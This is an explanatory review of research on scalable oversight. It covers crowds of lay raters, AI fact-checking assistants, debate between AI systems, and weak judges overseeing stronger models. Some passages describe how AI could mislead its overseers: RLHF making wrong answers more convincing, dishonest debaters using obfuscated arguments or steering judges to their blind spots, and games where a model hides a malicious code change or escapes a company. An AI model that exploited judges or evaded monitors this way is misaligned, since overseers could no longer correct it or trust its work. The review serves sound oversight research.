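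Using different chatbots would help somewhat, but perhaps not much, because leading models from different companies make many of the same errors. The problem is worst when raters consult the model whose answers they are checking. A model that generated a false claim may well label it true when asked to check it, and the crowd's ratings would then repeat the model's evaluation of its own output.

Some evidence suggests that chatbot use makes workers' answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how similar the summaries were, and scored the suspected chatbot summaries at 46% and the human ones at 27%. The chatbot summaries also kept more of the essential keywords, so a check on quality alone would have favoured them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers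 from crowds said they had seen chatbot use. Of those 44, 14 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

These studies measured similar wording, not shared mistakes in judging. They also dealt with surveys and writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Someone who only has to click on the better of two short replies gains little by consulting a chatbot, but a rater comparing two long technical answers could avoid a lot of reading. Of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience, 58 had used crowds to evaluate AI outputs, so how often raters consult chatbots for this work is worth measuring.

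Clicks are also harder to check than written answers. The most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found analyzes how people type, so it can't be used on a rater who only clicks "Reply A". Asking for a written reason, as Russell and colleagues did, gives a company something to examine and makes it harder for workers to skip the reading, but it also gives them a reason to use a chatbot.

Weighting raters by their agreement with the consensus could make matters worse. People who copy the same chatbot agree with one another almost perfectly, so once there are enough of them to shape the consensus, they look like the most reliable raters. Test items with known answers are a better safeguard if they include flaws the popular chatbots miss.

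## Do AI assistants and debates help lay judges catch errors?

Raters who secretly copy a chatbot add little to a crowd, but a company can openly give its raters an AI assistant and choose what parts of its work they see. Jain and colleagues tested this by having people fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024. In the first round, over 400 people worked without an assistant, and about five or six judged each sentence.

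Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%. The team also built an AI fact-checker from a Gemini model. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, 7.1 percentage points above the majority vote.

The vote improved accuracy less than it would have if the judges' mistakes had been independent. In a majority vote, five independent judges who are each right 75% of the time would reach about 90%, and three would reach 84%. An appendix to the paper gives the vote's accuracy as 84.7%, but that would still be only about as accurate as three independent judges. Some sentences evidently misled most of the people who checked them. The figures don't show whether people missed errors in those sentences or rejected true statements that looked wrong.

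### Sending people the uncertain cases

The AI fact-checker was less accurate than the crowd on the sentences where its verdicts varied most from run to run. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. This share predicted accuracy well. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of valid runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time.

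Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly overstates the gain, but other cut-offs below 74% also gave some improvement.

The gain is small because people judged only one sentence in seven. This also makes the method attractive to a company with a limited budget, which can use human judges only where they are most useful. But the method depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If it repeats a false claim with high confidence, no person sees the sentence.

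### Why quotations helped more than verdicts

The fact-checker was worse than people at judging those 280 sentences. To test whether it could still help them, the researchers compared a group without help to nine groups that each saw a different selection of its output. Each group had about 70 people. The table shows how often individuals were right under three of the arrangements. The 45% is an estimate from the study's other figures.

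| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's verdict tended to follow it, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Researchers call following a wrong verdict over-reliance. People who saw only the search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusion. They did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even if the AI has misread it.

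The bottom right figure is the most worrying for a crowd. If the sentences were equally hard and raters judged independently, a majority of 11 unaided raters would be right on about 79% of the sentences that the AI got wrong. If the raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the majority would be right on about 37%. The crowd's accuracy falls by more than 40 points, compared with 16 for an individual, because the AI has led most raters to the wrong answer, as a mistaken deepfake detector can.

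The evidence for showing only quotations is weaker than the evidence against showing wrong verdicts. Quotations were the only form of help that significantly beat no help, but with nine forms compared, a result that strong would appear by chance about one time in five even if none of them worked. Quotations also didn't significantly beat the fuller display in the bottom row. The harm from wrong verdicts shown with reasoning was much too large to be due to chance.

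In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still accepted the verdict when it was wrong.

### How much of the gain was practice?

The best result in the study came from a follow-up in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Using these votes instead of the unaided ones raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

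However, the follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a third round, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. At least some of the earlier two-point gain therefore probably came from practice. Some of this apparent practice effect could be selection, if better raters were more likely to return.

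Experienced raters may have learned to find the same evidence themselves, so the assistant would add little, but its verdicts could still mislead them. In the third round, raters who saw the full output, including the AI's confidence, were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, four percentage points lower than raters with no help. A company that tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps using it for a year could make its crowd less accurate.

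An AI's verdicts can be useful when the AI is more reliable and its reasons are easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for Los Angeles courts, which must check the paperwork when a debt collector sues and the debtor doesn't respond. The case files averaged 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quoted the supporting lines, with a link to the page.

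The 66 participants were law students with 80 minutes of training, so they were not lay raters. Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time than students without it. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant noticed this 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the others. They accepted a few wrong recommendations that unaided students would have rejected, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

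This assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, so following it was usually a good idea. Jain's raters, by contrast, saw verdicts only on the sentences where the AI was least reliable. The students could also settle most questions by reading one quoted line, such as one giving the date of a last payment. An accurate quotation from a website about nutrition or history may still leave a rater unsure whether the sentence being checked is true.

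### When people know that the AI is usually right

People who check a capable AI system soon learn that it is right most of the time, which may lead them to stop looking for errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which participants knew from the start that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not search the web. GPT-3.5's first answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

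People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's first answer every time. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before they began. This made no significant difference overall, though it helped on the questions the AI got wrong.

The overall score doesn't show how often participants missed the AI's errors. When the AI's first answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases, so they missed 62% of the errors. They also rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it, so the 72 successes overstate participants' skill.

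Recchia and colleagues did not pool participants' judgments, but their figures can be used to estimate how a crowd would have done. If the questions were equally hard and people judged independently, a majority vote of 11 people would be right about 79% of the time, more often than the AI. Yet it would catch only 19% of the AI's errors. Nearly all its advantage over a single person would come from no longer rejecting correct answers. Rejecting an answer when at least four of the 11 people objected would catch about 64% of the errors, but it would also reject 12% of the correct answers.

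In 40 of the successful conversations, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working as models become more consistent. The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues offers some support for this doubt, because training made wrong answers more consistent as well as more convincing.

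### Does research correct the first impression?

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each one, participants read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They earned $17.50 per question, and those in a second wave earned another $15 for each correct answer. Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer.

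The list of suggested questions did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and the AI 75%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have been useful to a non-expert, so a better list might have helped more. Ten other people researched the answers without seeing any AI output, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

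After researching the AI's answer, participants were more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who could earn a bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, a person may check three true statements in a plausible answer and feel reassured about the fourth.

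Alternatively, some of the questions may have been misleading. If a quick search on a point of contract law tends to turn up the general rule but not the exception, people would grow more confident in the wrong answer with or without an AI. The ten unaided people were also wrong on about a quarter of the questions. A larger unaided group that reported its confidence before and after research would help separate the two explanations.

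The AI's answers also seem to have made people's judgments more alike. Among those who saw the answers but not the research list, scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 in the unaided group. This narrower spread would be expected if most people kept most of the AI's answers. The similarity matters little to a company that employs one judge, but it means that people in a crowd share more errors.

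These results are less hopeful than those of the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable AI assistant scored higher than the assistant did and higher than they did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that trial's conversations and found that, on the general-knowledge questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, while those whose final answer was wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the trial, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

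One proposed explanation is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's word on the others. This would do better than either the person or the AI alone, without requiring anyone to recognise a bad argument. The advantage would disappear once the AI knew everything the person did.

But the message counts are weak evidence for that explanation. People probably ask more about difficult questions and also get more of them wrong, so the same pattern would appear even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis also found no such pattern in the trial's other task, which tested reading comprehension. The reanalysis shows only that the 2022 result could have an unexciting explanation.

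### Two AI systems that disagree

If people tend to accept the first plausible answer they read, one remedy is to show them the case against it as well. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not have found the flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

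Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge can often ask the consultant questions, but there is no opposing AI to suggest which ones to ask.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier debate experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters see a text that was hidden from the human judges, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues found a similar result in 2024 with AI debaters. They also found that judges were less accurate with more capable consultants, because the judges agreed with them more often.

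According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in the 2023 consultancies arose because the human consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who can read the hidden text can quote the missing passage. This explains much of debate's advantage in these experiments, which comes more from giving the judge information than from helping the judge reason.

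Two later studies tested debate on facts about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy with a single adviser. The difference was larger among people who began with mainstream views, who improved by about 7 points with debate and lost 7.5 with consultancy. A persuasive adviser could therefore talk well-informed people out of correct beliefs. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

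Carro's study used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two opposing statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a separate group given consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

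The 16-point rise probably exaggerates the effect. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. Because the group started below 50%, a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would have raised its score by almost 9 points on average. The final score alone is also not clearly better than guessing.

Two more groups in the study read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% before the debate to 59% after it, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. A gain of around 10 points is therefore a safer estimate, close to the 7 points in the COVID-19 study. Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether people did better after debate than after consultancy. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

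### Debate in front of a crowd

Carro and colleagues also put people who read a debate into groups of about three and took the majority vote of their judgments. Before the debate, about 47% of individuals and 43% of majorities were right. Afterwards, about 61% of individuals and 62.5% of majorities were right. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, voting lowered accuracy before the debate and raised it afterwards. Reading the debate raised individual accuracy by about 14 points, and voting then added only a point or two.

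Giving more weight to confident people raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%. Confidence after a debate was a useful signal in general. People who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so a company could accept their answers and send the others for further review. Groups that talked for up to ten minutes did not become more accurate, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Debate did not help Jain's raters. One of the ten groups saw two outputs from the AI fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Individuals were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than with no help. They also did not over-rely on the AI. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and together the arguments were twice as long as any other form of help, so many raters may have ignored them.

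### What changes when the judge is an AI?

Many recent debate experiments use a weaker AI as the judge because it is cheaper than hiring people, so their results may not apply to people. When Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The models' training had probably already covered many of the facts, so the debates gave them less new information than they gave the human participants. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't make it significantly more accurate.

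*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the best account of when AI judges benefit from debate. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, for which a computer can check every answer. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

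The experiment covered five pairs of strong and weak models. In three, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score was the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, and the share of these that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. Without a critic, one judge model worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had written. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they cannot tell which of these two conditions matters more.

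Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. If that were also true of people, a company could skip the debate and show each lay rater an answer with one independent critique, which would take much less time to read. None of these studies tested that on human judges. Giving different raters critiques from different models might also reduce shared errors.

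### When does debate beat a single adviser?

Three features of the human experiments made debate look useful, and real oversight may lack all of them.

Debate's advantage depends partly on hidden information. In the 2023 and 2024 reading experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, and the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text too. The studies of COVID-19 and obscure science had no hidden text, but the AI debaters knew facts that most participants did not, which has much the same effect. Debate seems to help people most when it gives them evidence they lack and can understand. It is less clear that it helps with a proof or a long program they can already see in full.

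The judges also had to choose between two answers, one of which was right. This makes the task easier, because any good reason to reject one is a reason to accept the other. A chatbot's reply to a medical question may be mostly right with one dangerous omission, and two debaters who defend opposite verdicts on it could both mislead. Elasky's judges lacked this advantage because they had to accept or reject a single solution, but they were AI models rather than humans.

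The last feature is a consultant that is wrong half the time. Suppose judges accept 80% of the consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while judges who hear a debate instead are right 80% of the time in both cases. The table shows each group's overall accuracy.

| Method | AI right half the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 50% | 95% |
| Judge after consultancy | 60% | 78% |
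| Judge after debate | 80% | 80% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy falls from 20 points to 2 when the AI is usually right, and both methods do much worse than accepting every AI answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare debate with an AI that argues for the answer it favours. As of 2025, they knew of no published study in which any oversight method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a leading model.

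However, accuracy again doesn't show how many errors are missed. Among 1,000 answers from the better AI, 50 would be wrong. Judges would catch 40 of them after a debate and 20 after a consultancy, and would wrongly reject 190 good answers either way. Someone who accepted every answer would catch none. The judges are a waste of money if the errors are harmless, but if one could kill a patient, it may be worth having an expert check the 230 answers rejected after a debate to find the 40 real mistakes.

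## What do oversight schemes built on many lay judges need to be true?

Any scheme that relies on many lay judges depends on at least four assumptions: most judges are right about each question, they make different mistakes, the AI system hasn't learned to exploit those mistakes, and someone has trustworthy answers to test the judges against. How much each assumption matters depends on whether the scheme is debate, task splitting or preference labelling. In preference labelling, which RLHF relies on, judges choose between outputs. In task splitting, people or AI systems break a hard question into easier parts, judges check the parts, and their verdicts combine into an answer to the whole question.

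Task splitting depends most on the majority of judges being right, because one wrong verdict on an important part can spoil the whole answer. Debate needs the majority to be right only on the point the two sides dispute. Preference labelling needs a correct majority even when a single person rates each pair, because the reward model learns from many similar pairs and ends up favouring whatever most raters favour. Lay majorities are sometimes wrong. In one survey, fewer than half of the readers rejected a chatbot's bad advice on chest pain.

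In all three schemes, adding judges helps only if their errors are largely independent. But in a debate every judge reads the same arguments, and even raters who work alone can share a view that experts don't, as Narayanan found with news summaries. Task splitting also requires that mistakes on different parts have different causes, since a shared misunderstanding could spoil several parts at once.

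Preference labelling is the most vulnerable to a system that adapts to its judges, because the training rewards approval. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people missed more wrong answers after the models were trained with RLHF, although the models often lacked the information to find the right answers. Debate also trains systems on judges' verdicts, but it gives an opponent a reason to expose any trick. In task splitting, a system that chooses how to divide the question could put its weakest reasoning in the part that judges check worst.

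All three schemes can collect votes without trusted answers, but then nobody can tell whether the votes are right. Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, but a developer would not have trusted answers to the questions that matter most.

### Why small steps might be enough

Optimists hope that judges will never have to assess a hard answer as a whole. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out that checking is often easier than producing. For example, someone who could never make a robot do a backflip can still recognise one. If an answer is too hard to check, a second system can point out a flaw and the first can reply, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. This depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and they say that only experiments can show where that is true.

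One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. To defend the claim, it must say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. If it gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half, it has to claim 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Its opponent points to the upper half, and the first AI must then divide that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

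A beginner at Go can't evaluate a strong player's move, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Similarly, a judge capable only of quick checks could in theory use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that includes finding the best play in Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of it.

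Lay crowds are very good at small, clear steps. Suppose an answer depends on 20 steps, and each judge gets each step right 95% of the time. One judge would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, but a majority of 11 independent judges would do so about 99.99% of the time. Now suppose that only 40% of judges are right about one of the steps. The 11 judges' chance of getting all 20 right falls to 25%, and 101 judges would have only about a 2% chance. Splitting a task into steps therefore helps a crowd only if most judges are right about every important step.

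Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI that does research honest. Human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. The systems must not hold back good arguments during training. A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time.

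Buhl and colleagues try to make the judges' job easier by excluding questions of value and choosing subjects on which they expect less systematic bias. They also limit the system to settings where a few mistakes can't do great damage. They still don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### Can debaters steer judges towards their blind spots?

Judges who rarely err on ordinary questions may still be wrong about many of the disputes that debaters bring them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. Suppose people err on 1% of the questions they normally face. Trained debaters choose which point to argue over, and if half of the disputes they bring to the judges fall within that 1%, the judges will be wrong about half the time. Adding more judges would not help, because people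 tend to make the same mistakes on these questions.

The post suggests letting the opposing debater overrule the human judges on a small, fixed share of questions. A claim then wins only if the argument for it doesn't depend on any small set of human answers. In theory this works if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the developer knows which questions to measure the share against.

Two objections in the comments are hard to answer. One reader asks how anyone could measure the judges' error rate when many questions have no known answers. A reply suggests comparing the judges with larger, more expert teams that take more time, or raising the allowance until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The other objection is that an opponent who has seen the question could overrule just the few answers that matter, and then true claims would fail too.

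### Parts that remain matters of judgment

In May 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* questioned whether splitting tasks would work for AI safety research itself. Three of its four authors also worked on the debate sketch, and one of them, Irving, helped invent debate, so this criticism comes from people who want such methods to succeed.

The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research used to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can do. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one specially trained model reveals about whether a different model is secretly pursuing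 its own goals. Splitting that question into smaller ones still leaves some that require judgment.

When a crowd decides by majority, splitting a question has to make every important part easy enough that more than half of the judges would get it right. According to the paper, splitting remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that condition is too weak for a majority vote. If 30% of judges would be right about the whole question and 40% about its hardest part, the part is easier, but a majority vote on it is still more likely to be wrong than a single judge.

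AI agents' mistakes may also be harder to spot than human ones, both because training on human approval removes the noticeable errors and because agents may make some mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. A human reviewer might never think to check for that.

Correct findings can also add up to a wrong conclusion, and judges who check each finding separately would miss the error. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten papers each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one assumption, and there is still a one in ten chance that it is false and the papers are no evidence either way, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5%, fifty times higher.

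The paper's remedies are mostly research proposals. It suggests choosing and training judges carefully, making AI agents point out their important decisions, and having reviewers hold structured discussions, but predicts that these won't be enough. It also proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check properly. A second agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original findings from it. The paper recommends testing any such method on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and on finished research whose results the AI has not seen. These tasks would at least supply trusted answers, but nobody knows whether success on them would carry over to questions that no expert can answer.

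Another response is to automate only work that doesn't need a human to judge the result. Anthropic built AI researchers that each try to fix one known failure in a model, with a benchmark to measure whether the fix works. This avoids relying on judges who miss some flaws, but benchmarks also miss some, and somebody has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

### How fast does oversight fail as the gap grows?

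Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent it. In the first, players look for a liar in their group. In the second, a model hides a malicious change in a computer program. The third is a simulated escape from an AI company, and the fourth is a debate in front of a weaker judge.

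They measured the models' general ability by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. They estimated these success rates at a gap of 400 points, where the stronger model would win about 91% of votes between the two.

| Game | Successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the liar | 13.5% |
| Hidden change in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

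The estimates already account for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Success generally falls further as the capability gap widens.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Elasky and colleagues correctly cite it as the highest rate of the four games, but random play almost never wins the other three. If lay judges were right 51.7% of the time on every question, a majority of 11 would be right about 55% of the time.

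More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the main debate test, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. If that holds for people, training or assisting the judges would be worth the effort. But AI models played both judge and debater, and the percentages come from lines fitted to the game results, so we can't use them to predict the capability gap at which a human crowd would fail.

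Debate's format may also be part of the problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate and 62.1% of the time after two AI advisers had tried to resolve their disagreement. However, the method assumes that the advisers are honest.

### When the trusted answers are wrong

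Measuring a crowd's errors requires correct answers, and on hard material even specialists may not have them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems with solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The researchers at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that in each case the model was right and the human solution had a subtle error.

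People found these errors because the model disagreed with the specialists and the answers were numbers that somebody could recompute. If the model and a specialist had made the same mistake, the model's answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

When flaws are rare, even a few wrong reference answers can badly distort a crowd's measured performance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and a crowd catches 70% of flawed outputs and flags 10% of sound ones. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, they mislabel about 20 sound outputs as flawed, roughly as many as the flawed outputs they label correctly. The crowd correctly passes most of those sound outputs, but each pass counts as a miss, so its measured catch rate falls to 40%. As AI systems improve, the reference answers must therefore become more accurate to measure the crowd equally well.

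Some questions have no agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time.

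The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time across all confidence levels. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of strongly confident judgments. A developer who used one researcher's unfiltered opinion as the trusted answer would therefore be checking the crowd against an answer that a second researcher would share only slightly more often than chance.

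The researchers may have known something despite their low agreement. If each were right 62% of the time and they erred independently, two of them would agree about 53% of the time, and a majority of 11 would be right about 80% of the time. But people who were guessing would agree almost as often, so we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the researchers were guessing. They might also have agreed more often with more time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that they had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

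Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that crowds suit tasks open to non-specialists and fail where judging takes knowledge of the subject. Their company, Forum AI, builds automated judges from experts' reasoning, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It interviews senior experts, turns their reasoning into written standards, and has other experts apply the standards to AI outputs. Two experts judging whether AI answers about the news were neutral reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clear standards can evidently help experts agree, although the standards themselves may miss something. If a larger panel still can't settle a case, Forum AI takes a majority vote, so some of its trusted answers also depend on a crowd, though one made up of experts.

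### A crowd as the first screen

A company could still use a lay crowd to decide what its experts should look at. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 200 are flawed. Nine lay raters judge each output, and an expert reviews any output that at least three of them flag. Experts also check 500 outputs chosen at random from the rest. The company hides 200 extra outputs with planted flaws among the real ones, and it knows from earlier trials with other raters how hard those flaws are to catch.

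The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that raters judge independently within each kind of output.

| Kind of output | Number | Raters who flag it | Outputs sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and ordinary | 9,300 | 5% | 78 |
| Sound but surprising | 500 | 30% | 269 |
| Plainly flawed | 80 | 80% | 80 |
| Subtly flawed | 80 | 35% | 53 |
| Flawed in a way lay raters can't see | 40 | 5% | fewer than 1 |

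The experts receive about 480 flagged outputs, of which 133 are flawed. The random check should find three or four more flaws, so about 63 of the 200 flawed outputs go undetected.

If a lay rating costs $0.50 and an expert review costs $40, the raters cost $45,900, including their work on the planted flaws, and the experts cost $39,200. The next table compares this design with some alternatives. All three crowd designs include the random check and the planted flaws.

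| Design | Expert reviews | Flaws missed, of 200 | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowd, experts check a random sample | 2,127 | 157 | $85,100 |
| Crowd, five flags of nine | 642 | 102 | $71,600 |
| Crowd, three flags of nine | 980 | 63 | $85,100 |
| Crowd, two flags of nine | 1,717 | 44 | $114,600 |
| Experts check everything | 10,000 | 0 | $400,000 |

For the same money, the three-flag crowd catches about three times as many flaws as experts who check outputs at random. It catches 39 more flaws than a majority vote, at about $350 for each additional flaw. Lowering the threshold to two flags catches another 19, but at about $1,550 each, because many more sound outputs go to the experts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a flaw can do. Writing the planted flaws would add perhaps $8,000 if each took an expert as long to write as an output takes to review, though the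 company could reuse some of them.

The planted flaws show whether the raters are still paying attention and whether the threshold still suits them. If half of the planted flaws are subtle, the subtle ones receive 900 ratings a month, enough to notice if the share of raters who flag them fell from 35% to 28%. That drop would reduce the share of subtle flaws that reach the experts from 66% to 48%. The company could then retrain its raters or lower the threshold. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a similar exercise for research, in which an AI hides errors in a collection of papers and an AI-assisted team tries to find them.

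Planted flaws don't change when the AI system does, however, so they can't show whether its own flaws have become harder to see. The random check can, but only imprecisely. If the experts found four flaws in a month's sample of 500 outputs, the true number among all that month's unflagged outputs could be anywhere from about 20 to 190. After a year of checking 500 outputs a month, with 42 flaws found in 6,000, the range would narrow to between 48 and 90 a month. New kinds of flaw that the experts find should also go into the planted set, since otherwise raters are tested only on flaws somebody has already thought of.

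All these figures assume that the experts are always right. If they wrongly rejected 2% of sound outputs, the random check would turn up about ten false flaws alongside the three or four real ones, and the company would believe that the crowd was missing about 255 flaws a month instead of 67. A second expert should review every flaw found in the random check. This would take little work, since there would be only about 14 of them, but it helps only if the two experts don't make the same mistakes.

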